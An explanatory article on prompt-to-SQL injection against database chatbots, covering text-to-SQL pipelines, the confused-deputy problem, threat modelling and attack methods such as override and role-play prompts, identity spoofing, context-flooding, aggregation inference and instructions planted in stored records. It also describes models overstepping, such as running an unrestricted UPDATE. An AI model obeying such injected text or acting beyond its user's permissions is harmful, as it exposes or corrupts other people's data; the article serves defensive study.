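# Chatbots that attack their own host: SQL injection when a user turns an AI system's tools against the deployer

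## How a chatbot comes to run SQL on a company's database

A database chatbot answers questions in ordinary language by looking things up in a company's records. It uses a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model translates each question into SQL, the command language of most business databases, a step researchers call text-to-SQL. Developers now build these chatbots into customer-support portals, web dashboards and internal analytics tools, according to Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues in *Words Become SQL* (2025).

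The arrangement gives the user, whoever types into the chat window, some influence over the commands that reach the database. A hostile user can try to make the model write a harmful command. An earlier paper by the same group, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, named this attack prompt-to-SQL injection. It targets the deployer, the company that runs the application and owns the data, and everyone whose records the company holds.

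### Tables, queries and accounts

For example, an online shop with a support chatbot might keep its records in a relational database, which stores data in tables. The `customers` table has 10,000 rows, one per customer, with columns for the customer number, name, email and address. The `orders` table has 50,000 rows, each with an order number, the customer number, a date, an amount and a free-text delivery note that the customer types at checkout.

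A query is a command in SQL. `SELECT` reads rows, `INSERT` adds them, `UPDATE` changes them, `DELETE` removes them, and `DROP` can remove a whole table. A `WHERE` clause limits a command to the rows that meet a condition. For example, `SELECT order_date, amount FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5` returns the date and amount of each order from customer 5. Without the `WHERE` clause, it returns them for all 50,000 orders.

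Programs, like people, log in to a database with an account (called a "role" in many database products). The database checks each command against the permissions of the account that sent it. These permissions can be narrow. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, gives the example of a website whose login page only needs to read usernames and passwords, while its sign-up page needs to insert them. A company can enforce that difference only if the two pages use separate accounts.

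Our shop has not done this. It has one shared database account, which can read and write everything, and the chatbot uses it too. Customer number 5, who has logged in on the website and opened the chat, has no database account. Only the web application records that the person at the keyboard is number 5. The database receives every command from the shared account, whichever customer triggered it.

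This setup is careless but not unusual. In their test application, a job marketplace, Pedro and colleagues gave the chatbot a database connection with permission to access all tables and run any type of statement. Their later article reports that assistants often hold broad database credentials, but gives no count.

### Classic SQL injection and its cure

SQL injection is decades older than database chatbots. It becomes possible when a program inserts a visitor's text directly into a command. Suppose a web page looks up an account balance by name. The developer has written most of the command, `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '...'`, and the program puts whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `tom` gets Tom's balance.

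The textbook attack is to type `tom' or '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name early, so the database runs the rest as part of the command. The condition becomes "the name is tom, or 1 equals 1". Since 1 always equals 1, every row matches and the command returns everyone's balance.

Parameterised queries, also known as prepared statements, prevent this attack. The developer writes the command in advance with a placeholder for the value: `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`. The program passes the visitor's text separately, as the value for that placeholder. The structure of the command is already fixed, so nothing in the text can alter it. If the visitor tries the same trick, the database searches for a customer whose name is the entire string `tom' or '1'='1` and presumably finds none.

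Placeholders can stand only for values, not for table names, column names or sort directions. OWASP recommends taking these from the program's own code or checking them against a list of permitted entries.

SQL injection is now rare in websites, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, though he gives no figures. In his December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he writes that the attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults.

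### The query cycle of a database chatbot

A language model cannot log in to anything. It receives text and returns text. The software that turns its text into action is the middleware, which sits between user, model and database, builds the prompts (the texts that go to the model) and executes what the model asks for. LangChain, a popular library for building such applications, is one example. Suppose customer number 5 types "How many orders have I placed?" The cycle then runs like this:

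1. The middleware fills in a prompt template. Into prepared instructions it inserts the customer's question and the database schema, which is the list of tables and their columns, and it sends the result to the model.
2. The model writes a query, for instance `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5`.
3. The middleware cuts the query out of the model's reply and runs it on the database, which returns a number, say 7.
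4. The middleware appends the query and its result to the earlier prompt and calls the model again. The model writes "You have placed 7 orders", and the middleware passes the sentence to the chat window.

Pedro and colleagues print the default template of LangChain's original component for querying SQL databases. It first tells the model that it is an expert in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. It then sets a maximum number of results, forbids queries for all the columns of a table, and restricts the model to the tables listed. The template ends with four fields, Question, SQLQuery, SQLResult and Answer, which are filled in as one running text. The middleware inserts the question, the model writes the query, the middleware adds the result, and the model writes the answer.

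The template has slots for the schema, the row limit and the question, but not for the identity of the person asking. To get their chatbot to query only the current user's records, the researchers had to add an instruction to the template and modify LangChain to insert the logged-in user's number. Our shop has to make the same changes for the model to interpret "I" as customer number 5. Even then, the query includes the condition `customer_id = 5` only if the model writes it, and the shared account has permission to run the query without it.

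The research field's definition of text-to-SQL also leaves out whether the user is allowed to see the data. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, defines a text-to-SQL system as one that takes a question and a schema and produces a query whose results match the intent of the question. A model that responds to a request for every customer's email address with a working query meets this definition, whoever made the request.

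Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The best published result in the survey on BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions over 95 real-world databases, is 81.67% of questions answered correctly. Filtering on a single customer number is much easier than most BIRD questions, so the shop should expect a far lower error rate. But a filter that the model sometimes omits is a poor way to keep 10,000 customers' records separate.

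### One query, many queries, or fixed tools

A chatbot that follows the cycle above is called a SQL chain. It runs one query per question, and its steps are fixed in advance. LangChain's developer tutorial *Build a Question/Answering system over SQL data* notes that such a chain runs a query for any input, even "hello", and cannot handle questions that need more than one query.

A SQL agent may run several queries, choosing each one based on the last result. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as "run this query", known as a tool call. The application carries out the request and adds the result to the model's prompt. The tutorial's agent has four tools, which list the tables, show the structure of chosen tables with a few sample rows, check a draft query, and run a query.

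The agent was asked which country's customers had spent the most at a sample digital media store. It listed the store's eleven tables, looked up the structure of three, drafted a SQL query, had the query checked and ran it. The answer was the USA, with $523.06. In another run, the agent queried a table named `albums`, which did not exist. The database returned an error, so the agent looked up the correct name and tried again.

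This persistence helps honest users, but it also means that a deployer may see a harmful query retried after it fails. The checking step is not a reliable safeguard, because LangChain's current documentation describes it as a model looking for common mistakes, and a query that steals data can be written without any. The tutorial's prompt forbids commands that change the database, but this only instructs the model and doesn't limit the account's permissions. LangChain warns that its sample tools are not meant to be secure or for production use. It tells developers to keep the connection's permissions as narrow as possible, which it says will "mitigate, though not eliminate" the risk.

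Tooling has also moved to agents. According to Leanpub's *Natural-Language SQLite*, a chapter of a programming book, an agent with SQL tools has replaced LangChain's old chain component, which has been deprecated for over a year.

In a more conservative design, the model writes no SQL. The developer gives it fixed tools that take only parameters. The shop might offer `get_order(order_number)`, which runs a parameterised query that the developer wrote and tested. The model picks the tool and supplies the number. The database treats whatever text the model supplies as a value, so parameterisation again prevents SQL injection.

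Tools with fixed queries can still expose other customers' data. If customer number 5 asks about an order that belongs to somebody else, the model may pass that order's number to the tool, and the query will run. OWASP warns of the same problem in ordinary web applications, where an attacker can replace a permitted value with a forbidden one without SQL injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes this fault in systems where a model fills in requests to internal services that do not check whether the user may see the data. The tool's code therefore has to confirm that the order belongs to customer number 5, using the customer number from the login session rather than one supplied by the model.

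Predefined queries make a chatbot less flexible. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data flows through agents, argues that they force developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a serious problem for an analyst's assistant, which is meant to answer questions nobody foresaw. It matters much less for a support chatbot, because most of the shop's customers want to know where their parcel is, and a few tools would be enough to help them.

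### Why parameters do not help when the model writes the command

Developers who know about SQL injection tend to try parameterised queries first, but these don't prevent it in a SQL chain or agent. Parameterisation protects a command written by a trusted developer from values supplied by an untrusted user. In a SQL chain or agent, the model writes the whole command under the influence of the user's text, so there is no trusted command to protect.

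Even if the deployer requires the model to use placeholders for every value, a customer may still obtain other customers' data. Suppose customer number 5 asks in plain English for a list of all customers, and the model writes `SELECT name, email FROM customers`. The query is well-formed and contains no values to bind, and the account has permission to run it, so the database returns 10,000 names and email addresses. The chat message need not contain any SQL either, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out, so a filter that scans it for stray quotation marks or SQL keywords may find nothing.

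In their analysis, the model carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, usually without adding a new weakness of its own. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that someone without that authority gets it to use on their behalf.

David C doubts that the model itself can be built to separate instructions from data. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so a developer can keep them apart. A model processes its instructions, the customer's question and the query results as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next. Training a model to give priority to its instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in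 the way SQL injection is. His argument is based on how present models work, so it does not prove that future ones will have the same limit, but it is reason enough for a deployer to assume today that prompt injection cannot be fully prevented.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the deployer's instructions. Prompt-to-SQL injection is prompt injection that results in a harmful database query. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a systematic review of such attacks, divides what a model reads into three parts: the system prompt, which holds the deployer's instructions; the user's message; and data, such as documents, web pages and the results of tool calls. Prompt injection is direct when the attacker's text is in the user's message and indirect when it is in the data.

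In the shop, customer number 5 would carry out a direct injection by typing the attack into the chat. In an indirect injection, another customer could place an order and write instructions to the model in the delivery note, without ever opening the chat. The note stays in the `orders` table until someone's question makes the chatbot read that row, and the model then receives the instructions along with the dates and amounts. In a SQL chain, the only query has already run by then, so the instructions can distort the answer but cannot trigger another query. A SQL agent can still send more queries after reading them. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes that the text need not be visible to people, as long as the model processes it.

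Model vendors rank these sources by authority. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary of vendors' documents, the deployer's prompt has high authority, the user's message has medium authority, and tool results and retrieved documents have none. A model that behaved as intended would never obey instructions in the delivery note, but prompt injection succeeds when a model fails to follow the ranking.

Their definition also requires a trusted instruction for the attack to override. If the shop never told its chatbot to keep customers' records separate, customer number 5 can simply ask for somebody else's orders. It is then debatable whether the request is an injection, although it exposes the records either way.

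Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that prompt injection again heads OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models, although few such incidents are on record. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block the attack that few successes become public. The low count could also mean that attackers have rarely tried. The ranking reflects expert judgement more than recorded harm, since practitioners' votes made up 75% of it and data from 6,639 incidents the other 25%.

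## Writing the threat model when the user and the model act together

A threat model is a written description of who might attack a system, what they want and what means they have. For an ordinary website, developers treat the visitor as a possible attacker and assume that the company's own software does what they wrote. This division doesn't hold for a database chatbot, because the visitor's text influences the commands that the company's software writes. If customer number 5 gets the shop's chatbot to read other people's orders, the customer supplies the aim, and the model supplies the SQL, the knowledge of the schema and the database connection.

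The user and the model collude, in the sense used here, when the model's abilities and access serve the user's aim against the deployer. They don't need to have agreed on anything. The model may have given the customer's message more weight than the deployer's instructions, or it may have followed a request that nobody had forbidden. The shop loses the same records either way, so its threat model doesn't need to explain what the model intended.

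### Who the victim is

In an attack through a delivery note, the victim is usually the person who later asks the chatbot a question and gets a false answer or has their data misused. When customer number 5 types the attack, the user benefits. The victims are the shop and other customers, who aren't in the conversation and can't notice that anything is wrong.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect and direct prompt injection by different failures. In indirect injection, the model follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the action does not serve the user's task. Both conditions must hold. If a recipe website tells a cooking assistant to bake at 350°F, the source is unauthenticated, but following the instruction serves the task, so it is not an injection. In direct injection, an authenticated user makes a request that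 conflicts with the deployer's instructions.

Some defences against indirect injection therefore fail against a hostile user. A program that compares each tool call with the user's request may catch an instruction from a delivery note, but it will pass a query that does what customer number 5 asked for. Confirmation steps have the same limit. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends human approval for high-impact actions and gives the example of a mail assistant whose user reviews every draft before sending it. This protects the user from a stranger's email, but a hostile user would approve the harmful action, so the shop needs its own approver.

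### Four combinations of user and model

Suppose the shop's system prompt tells the model to discuss only the logged-in customer's orders and never to change a record. Customer number 5 may be honest or hostile, and the model may or may not follow these rules.

When an honest customer asks how many orders they have placed and the model filters the query by their customer number, the customer gets the correct count. A demonstration like this is weak evidence of safety, because the shared database account would also have run the query without the filter.

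A model may also exceed its remit when the customer is honest. For example, a customer asks why a parcel is late, and an over-eager model looks up other orders to the same street, finds them late too, and quotes a neighbour's delivery note in its answer. Or a customer asks the model to correct a misspelt address, and it runs an `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause, which overwrites all 10,000 addresses.

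Siu and colleagues describe two versions of this failure. In task drift, the model's whole course of action departs from the user's task. For example, a cooking assistant that should order ingredients also buys a pan because the recipe recommends one. In capability misuse, the assistant keeps to the task but takes an action that doesn't belong in it, such as searching the user's medical records before suggesting a recipe. Both examples are hypothetical. OWASP also lists harmless but poorly written prompts and poorly performing models among the triggers of damaging actions. A filter that checks the customer's message for signs of attack won't catch these failures, because the message doesn't contain an attack.

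A hostile customer may face a model that follows the shop's rules. If the customer asks for every customer's email address, the model declines. However, the rules protect the shop only against the requests they cover. If the rules forbid naming other customers but allow statistics, the customer could ask how many orders went to a street with only one house. The customer can also reword a refused request and try again.

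The remaining combination is a hostile user and a model that breaks the rules. Synack's *Hidden Database Access in Your AI Stack* gives an example from a security test of a real chatbot. After an input filter rejected direct attempts, the tester attached a request for the database's structure to an ordinary question about a number of projects, and the chatbot returned a table's structure and columns. The test demonstrated no further damage, as the chatbot timed out when the tester tried to run system commands.

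The shop cannot tell from a message alone whether the customer is honest, and it cannot know in advance whether the model will comply, so it should plan for a hostile customer and a model that breaks the rules. Unlike a filter for hostile messages, limits on what the database account can do also protect honest customers from a model that does more than they asked.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and to let it save them, Hardy and his colleagues gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also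 held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permission for the customer's files and its own permission for the home directory, but no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved this, because someone with proper access might want output in the home directory. The engineers added a command for switching between the two sources of authority, but some applications soon needed more.

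Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file could not provide one for that file.

He also notes that the debugging code was correct when the team wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, if the shop had a chatbot for trusted analysts that used the shared account, and then opened it to customers, the chatbot would become a confused deputy even if nobody changed its code.

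Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that a language model is a harder case than a compiler because it holds more authority than the current request needs, its choices vary even for identical inputs, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. They conclude that the classical remedies fail because they assume a deputy that can tell an instruction from data. This conclusion is too strong for capabilities, since a chatbot that held only customer number 5's capabilities would have no second authority to misuse. The argument applies to a chatbot that holds the shop's authority and must decide when to use it for a customer.

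### The definition applied to one query

Siu and colleagues turn the confused deputy into a condition that a designer can check. Let R be the set of permissions, where the pair (a, b) is in R if a may access b. An agent acting for a logged-in user is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user is not allowed to access the resource, but the agent is, and it does so for the user. In their example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary.

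In the earlier example, customer number 5 asked for a list of all customers, and the request became `SELECT name, email FROM customers`. If the target is customer number 6's row, the query meets the condition, because customer number 5 is not allowed to read that row but the chatbot's account can. The same is true of 9,999 of the table's 10,000 rows. With `WHERE customer_id = 5` added, the query returns only customer number 5's own row, which that customer is allowed to read, so the condition no longer holds.

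To apply this test, the shop has to set permissions for each row. If it treated the whole `customers` table as one resource, customer number 5 would have access either to everyone's details or to nobody's, not even their own. Customer number 5 also has no database account, so the database can check whether the agent may read a row, but not whether the customer may.

The condition does not depend on intent, so it covers both the hostile customer and the honest customer whose chatbot reads a neighbour's delivery note. It does not cover every action that goes beyond what the user asked for. The cooking assistant that reads its own user's medical records is not a confused deputy, because the user is allowed to see those records.

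A deployer needs to compare permissions as well as check logins. Siu and colleagues classify the confused deputy as a failure of source authorisation, but their formal test for that property accepts any instruction from an authenticated source, and customer number 5 is authenticated. They compare permissions in a separate test for data isolation, which checks whether information may flow from its source to its destination.

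Much of the framework relies on idealised functions, such as one that identifies which piece of text caused an action. The authors call this an open research problem. The confused deputy condition is easier to apply because it requires only the logged-in identity, the rows involved and the list of permissions.

### Whether to count on the model's obedience

Baig and colleagues assume an attacker with complete control of the model, who can feed it any text and thereby choose every tool call and argument. The attacker can also send forged web requests to the tool server, hold a valid account with limited rights, and read everything the agent receives. The attacker cannot forge the login system's signatures, obtain database credentials, run code on the server or change its source code. Under these assumptions, the system must never return a row that the logged-in person is not entitled to see.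 The security argument therefore does not depend on how often prompt injection succeeds.

David C takes the deployer's perspective and similarly advises developers to assume that a successful injection does as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. For the shop, this means writing the threat model as if customer number 5 could query the database directly through the shared account.

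The main drawback of this position is the engineering work it requires. Baig and colleagues use structural isolation of tenants (the separate clients of a shared system), so the model doesn't choose whose data to read. The strictest form of this isolation requires changes to the production database. One way of filtering by a list of permitted tenants also produced a 57-fold latency ratio before they rewrote the query.

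Their guarantee covers only the rows that the system returns, so the shop would need another rule for changes and deletions. It also gives little protection when the logged-in person has broad access. If a support employee is allowed to see all 10,000 customers, an attacker who uses a delivery note to take over the model in that employee's session can see them all too.

A deployer can instead trust the model's training. Vendors' documents rank the deployer's instructions above the user's, and researchers have trained models to respect such rankings. A deployer who writes "show customers only their own orders" in the system prompt, with no other control, relies entirely on the model to follow this ranking.

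This takes almost no work to set up and requires no changes to the database. Training can also address misuse that permissions cannot express. The shop may need to let support employees read any order, but only to resolve a complaint. The database cannot distinguish an employee doing that from one looking up a former partner's address, but a model might decline the request if the conversation made the purpose clear. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that privilege separation cannot distinguish proper from improper uses of the same permission.

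They are nevertheless sceptical of training as a defence, because they think it teaches models to recognise known patterns of attack rather than work out which text is directing an action, and it can reduce a model's abilities without making it robust. The user's place in the ranking makes the problem harder. A model can treat a delivery note as having no authority, but it has to obey customer number 5 most of the time and recognise the exceptions. In one of their examples, a customer asks a chatbot to explain a confidential pricing algorithm. The same request might be proper from an internal auditor, so the model needs reliable information about who is asking.

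Repeated attempts make even a low failure rate dangerous. Suppose a model complies with one hostile message in 100. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the rate is one in 10,000, the attacker needs about 6,900 messages for a 50% chance, and a script could send that many unless the shop limits how many messages a customer can send. These rates are illustrative, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts would probably do better. Baig and colleagues note that passing any number of tests puts a bound on the failure rate but cannot show that failure is impossible.

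The two approaches are compatible in practice, and Baig and colleagues do not object to detecting attacks as an extra measure. The approaches differ on what the safety case may depend on. To protect other customers' records, where one successful attack could expose 10,000 people, the shop should not rely on the model's obedience at all. It can still use training to reduce the misuse that permissions cannot prevent. If the shop cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

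### SQL injection or excessive agency

Security specialists disagree about what to call these attacks. The tester in Synack's account rejects "conventional SQL injection" in favor of "prompt injection / excessive agency" because there was no evidence that he sent malicious SQL directly into a vulnerable field. His example is less clear-cut than this suggests, since the message he quotes did contain a short SQL command. Still, the agent decided what to run, and the command reached the database with the agent's authority.

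OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected or manipulated, whatever the cause. It attributes the weakness to tools with unnecessary functions or permissions, and to actions that nobody independently approves. In one of its examples, which closely matches the shop, a tool that should only read data connects with an account that can also insert, update and delete.

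Other sources still use the term SQL injection. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* says that running model-written queries without proper parameterisation leads to SQL injection, and describes a user who asks a chat feature to delete every table. NVD's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also classifies a flaw in LangChain's SQL chain as SQL injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the attack LLM2SQLi because it can have the same consequences as classic SQL injection, including unauthorised reading and modification of data.

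The standard definition of SQL injection, which GCVE's *CWE-89* reproduces, only partly fits chatbots. It covers programs that build an SQL command from outside input without neutralising elements that could modify the intended command. A chatbot does build commands from outside input, but a plain-English request contains no SQL syntax to neutralise, and there is no intended command to modify until the model writes one.

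What developers call this problem affects how they try to fix it. "SQL injection" may lead them to use placeholders, which do not help here. "Excessive agency" points them to the account's permissions, which the shop can reduce. That term also covers cases where the customer is honest but the model is over-eager. "Prompt-to-SQL injection" is still useful when the customer is hostile, because it identifies both the attacker's method and the system at risk.

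OWASP's priorities have moved towards permissions. Its 2025 list ranked improper output handling fifth and excessive agency sixth. The 2026 list ranks excessive agency third and improper output handling last, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, says excessive agency is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. He recommends limiting in advance what a fooled agent can reach.

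### Drawing up the threat model

The shop can build its threat model in four steps.

1. **Parties.** List everyone whose text can reach the model and everyone whose data its tools can reach, and note what each person may do without the chatbot. For the shop, these are the customer in the chat, all other customers, support employees and the suppliers of any outside tools. Anyone who can open an account may be hostile.

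2. **Assets.** List what the shop could lose. This includes the confidentiality of customers' records, the accuracy of addresses and amounts, and the availability of the database, which Siu and colleagues leave outside their framework. The schema also belongs on the list, since it helps an attacker plan further queries.

3. **Entry points.** List every route by which text or requests arrive. The chat window and the delivery notes are two. If the chatbot keeps a memory between conversations, a false statement that someone is an administrator could take effect days later. An attacker may also bypass the chat window and send requests directly to the tool server.

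4. **Authority behind each tool.** For each tool, record the account it uses and compare what the tool can do with what the customer may do. Assume that a hostile customer chooses the tool and every argument.

If the shop had a query tool, a fixed order lookup and a tool for emailing receipts, the fourth step might produce the table below for customer number 5.

| Tool | Authority behind it | What the customer may do | Excess authority |
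|---|---|---|---|
| Run a query | Shared account: read, change or delete anything | Read their own details and orders | All other customers' records, and every change or deletion |
| `get_order(order_number)` | Shared account, through one fixed query | Read their own orders | Any other order, one at a time, unless the code checks who owns it |
| Email a receipt | The shop's mail account: send any text to any address | Receive their own receipts | Messages to strangers in the shop's name |

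The last column lists the places where the chatbot can become a confused deputy. For each entry, the shop has to remove the excess authority, add a check outside the model, or accept the risk.

The table assumes that only customer number 5 influences the model. Once the chatbot reads another customer's delivery note, that customer may influence it too. David C cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a chatbot that has read another customer's note should lose any tool that customer could not use.

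The shop should repeat the fourth step whenever it adds a tool, widens an account's permissions or opens the chatbot to a new group of users.

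## The kinds of attack and how each works

Some attacks on a database chatbot require only a database account with too many permissions. Others require an agent that can run several queries, or a database field that strangers can fill in. Deployers can check for these conditions to see which attacks their own system allows.

*When Prompts Become Payloads* (Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by their wording. The attacker may type SQL, describe a forbidden item without naming it, tell the model to override its instructions, supply the start of a text for the model to finish, or combine these with an ordinary question. This grouping is useful for building filters, because filters check wording. It is less useful for judging the damage, since an attacker could use any of these wordings to read, change or delete records.

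### Plain requests to an unrestricted chatbot

The simplest attack is to ask the chatbot directly for what the attacker wants. It works if the deployer's prompt contains no rule against the request and the database account has permission to carry it out. Customer number 5's request for a list of all customers, described earlier, was one such attack.

Pedro and colleagues tried three such requests on their job marketplace, using LangChain's original prompt template. They typed an SQL command that deletes a table, asked in plain English for a change to some records, and asked for the contents of the users table. All three worked every time. The template's ban on querying all columns did not stop the third request because it restricted only how the query was written, regardless of who was asking. The model listed all five columns by name instead.

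Such a request can look like ordinary work. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security study of six data-analysis agents, describes a user who asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table. The agent uses its shared account to open a table of taxpayers' personal details that the user has no right to see.

An attacker can do anything the database account can do, including delete a whole table. The attack appears in the query log as a `SELECT` on `customers` without a customer number, or as a `DROP` that no employee sent. The shop would have trouble spotting it because the website sends its own commands through the same account.

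### Learning the schema by asking

An attacker who knows the names of tables and columns can ask for them precisely. An outsider starts without this knowledge, so Pedro and colleagues treat schema discovery as the first step of an attack. This step works only if the model has the schema in its prompt or can look it up, and if the attacker can see output that depends on the schema, such as the generated query, an error message or the model's description of the schema.

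Many tools for analysts display the generated SQL so that users can check it. Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, reconstructed schemas from such queries in four steps:

1. They sent the target model a batch of random strings and questions about the database's structure.
2. A second model, GPT-4, read the resulting queries and guessed the tables, columns and data types. For example, a query for `name` from `STUDENTS` reveals one table and one column, and it suggests that tables for courses or grades may exist.
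3. GPT-4 wrote 30 new questions to uncover the missing parts, and the researchers sent these to the target.
4. GPT-4 assembled the schema from all the replies.

Random strings work because a model set up to write SQL tends to write a query for any input, using table and column names from the schema it was given.

Klisura and Rios measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed names and wrong guesses. On Spider, a collection of 200 test databases with about five tables each, their full method scored 0.973 for table names against GPT-4. When they told GPT-4 to answer "N/A" to nonsense and to questions about the schema, the score fell only to 0.772. The same instruction worked much better against random strings alone, cutting GPT-4's score from 0.652 to 0.014, though Llama 2's fell only from 0.893 to 0.502.

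Columns were harder to recover. On BIRD, whose databases have more tables, the score for tables and columns together rose from 0.352 with 50 initial inputs to 0.601 with 300. The models tested are old, and newer ones may handle nonsense better. But ordinary questions would still leak the schema, because a correct query has to name real tables, and telling the chatbot to refuse such questions would make it useless.

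The shop's chatbot doesn't show its queries, so customer number 5 would have to get the names from its answers. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, Park describes how an attacker could learn the name of a test agent's employee table this way. The attacker doesn't need the exact wording of the hidden prompt, only an idea of how the service is organised.

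Schema discovery does little direct harm, although table names can reveal what a company is working on. It leaves a series of messages that are nonsensical or about database tables rather than parcels, and sometimes failed queries for tables that don't exist.

### Getting past a rule against writes

Suppose the shop adds a sentence to the prompt that forbids any command that changes the database, but leaves the account able to write.

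Pedro and colleagues added such a rule to their template. They first sent a short message telling the model to ignore its instructions and delete the users table, which failed. They then asked the chatbot to ignore its instructions and act as a database assistant that can run any query, and it deleted the table. The role may have helped because deleting a table is a normal request for such an assistant. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, but they did not try to improve the wording.

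An attacker can instead use a long conversation to weaken the deployer's rules. In this attack, which Wang and colleagues call policy forgetting, the user sends many complex but harmless requests until the results fill much of the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. The rules then have less influence on what the model writes, and the agent may run a query it refused at the start. This can affect any rule that exists only in the prompt, including rules about reading data.

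If the chatbot has write access to the database, a customer could use it to lower the amount of an order, send someone else's parcel to a new address or delete the order history. If the chatbot is only supposed to read data, any `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` or `DROP` it sends is a sign of an attack or a serious mistake. An unusual role-play or a long series of pointless requests in the chat record may also be a sign of an attack.

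### Getting past a rule about whose data to read

A rule that customers may see only their own records depends on the model identifying the user correctly. Pedro and colleagues' chatbot had such a rule in its prompt, along with the logged-in user's number. An attacker claimed to be user 2 and asked for "their own" email address, and the chatbot gave out user 2's address. By then the prompt contained two text statements about the user's identity, one from the login session and one from the attacker, and the model relied on the attacker's.

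In the shop, customer 5 would claim to be customer 6, and the model would write a query with the condition `customer_id = 6`. A program that only checks for a filter would let this query through.

Park used a more elaborate story to access tables closed to all ordinary users. The attacker repeatedly claimed that all the data concerned him, and added invented question-and-answer pairs that linked his name to the restricted tables. Developers often put such examples in prompts because models imitate the pattern. The test agent imitated it even though two separate prompts prohibited access to those tables. Wang and colleagues also put forged statements about identity and access rights into the data that an agent reads, so the false claim doesn't have to come from the chat.

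This attack exposes other people's records. The customer number in the query doesn't match the one in the session, but only the middleware can detect this, because it has the record of who logged in.

A customer can also learn protected facts without breaking any rule if the chatbot gives out totals or averages over other people's records. Suppose only one customer lives in a certain postcode. Another customer asks for the total value of this month's orders and gets $412,350, then asks for the same total without that postcode and gets $412,120. The difference of $230 is what the customer in that postcode spent.

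Each query is acceptable by itself, so the attack can be detected only by looking at the whole sequence. In one of Wang and colleagues' techniques, the agent plans that sequence. The user states a general goal, and the agent breaks it into permitted queries and combines the results.

### Instructions stored in a record

A stored attack needs a field that the attacker can fill in and the chatbot later reads, such as the delivery note at the shop.

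Pedro and colleagues planted a false answer in a job description. The text began with the label LangChain's template uses for the final answer, followed by a statement that there were no job postings. Because the template is one running text, the model probably treated the planted line as an already completed answer. The chatbot then told other users who asked about jobs that there were none. With the same method, a hostile customer could make the shop's chatbot tell a support employee that no orders are waiting.

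The damage is greater if the model can also send email. In Park's example, a support employee asks for a customer's purchase record, and the query also returns text planted by an attacker, who never has to use the chatbot. The model then writes a fake security notice with a link to a malicious website and emails it to other employees instead of summarising the record.

Planted text can mislead an agent without containing a command. Wang and colleagues describe an uploaded file with a rule that all revenue should be multiplied by 1.5, while the database's own description specifies the stored amount. The agent has no instructions about which source to prefer, so it follows the file and reports an inflated figure. A filter that looks for instructions to ignore earlier instructions would not flag the file. In their tests, however, false facts placed in table descriptions and similar fields often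 had no effect, because the agents did not reliably read those fields.

Some chatbots search for records by meaning. They convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A vector store holds these lists so the program can find the closest match to a question. Park describes an attacker who submits a harmful entry with a title close to what other people are likely to ask. The entry can then come up for many users, even though none of them types its exact title.

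*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* treats the problem as one of data flow, with the informal rule that unsanitised data should not flow into the prompt. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the shop's chatbot from reading any delivery notes. Customers tracking a parcel might not need the notes, but an employee investigating a failed delivery would.

Stored attacks leave better evidence than most, because the planted text stays in the database, where the shop can search for it. But the harmful action appears in an innocent person's session, so an investigator who looks only at the log may suspect that person.

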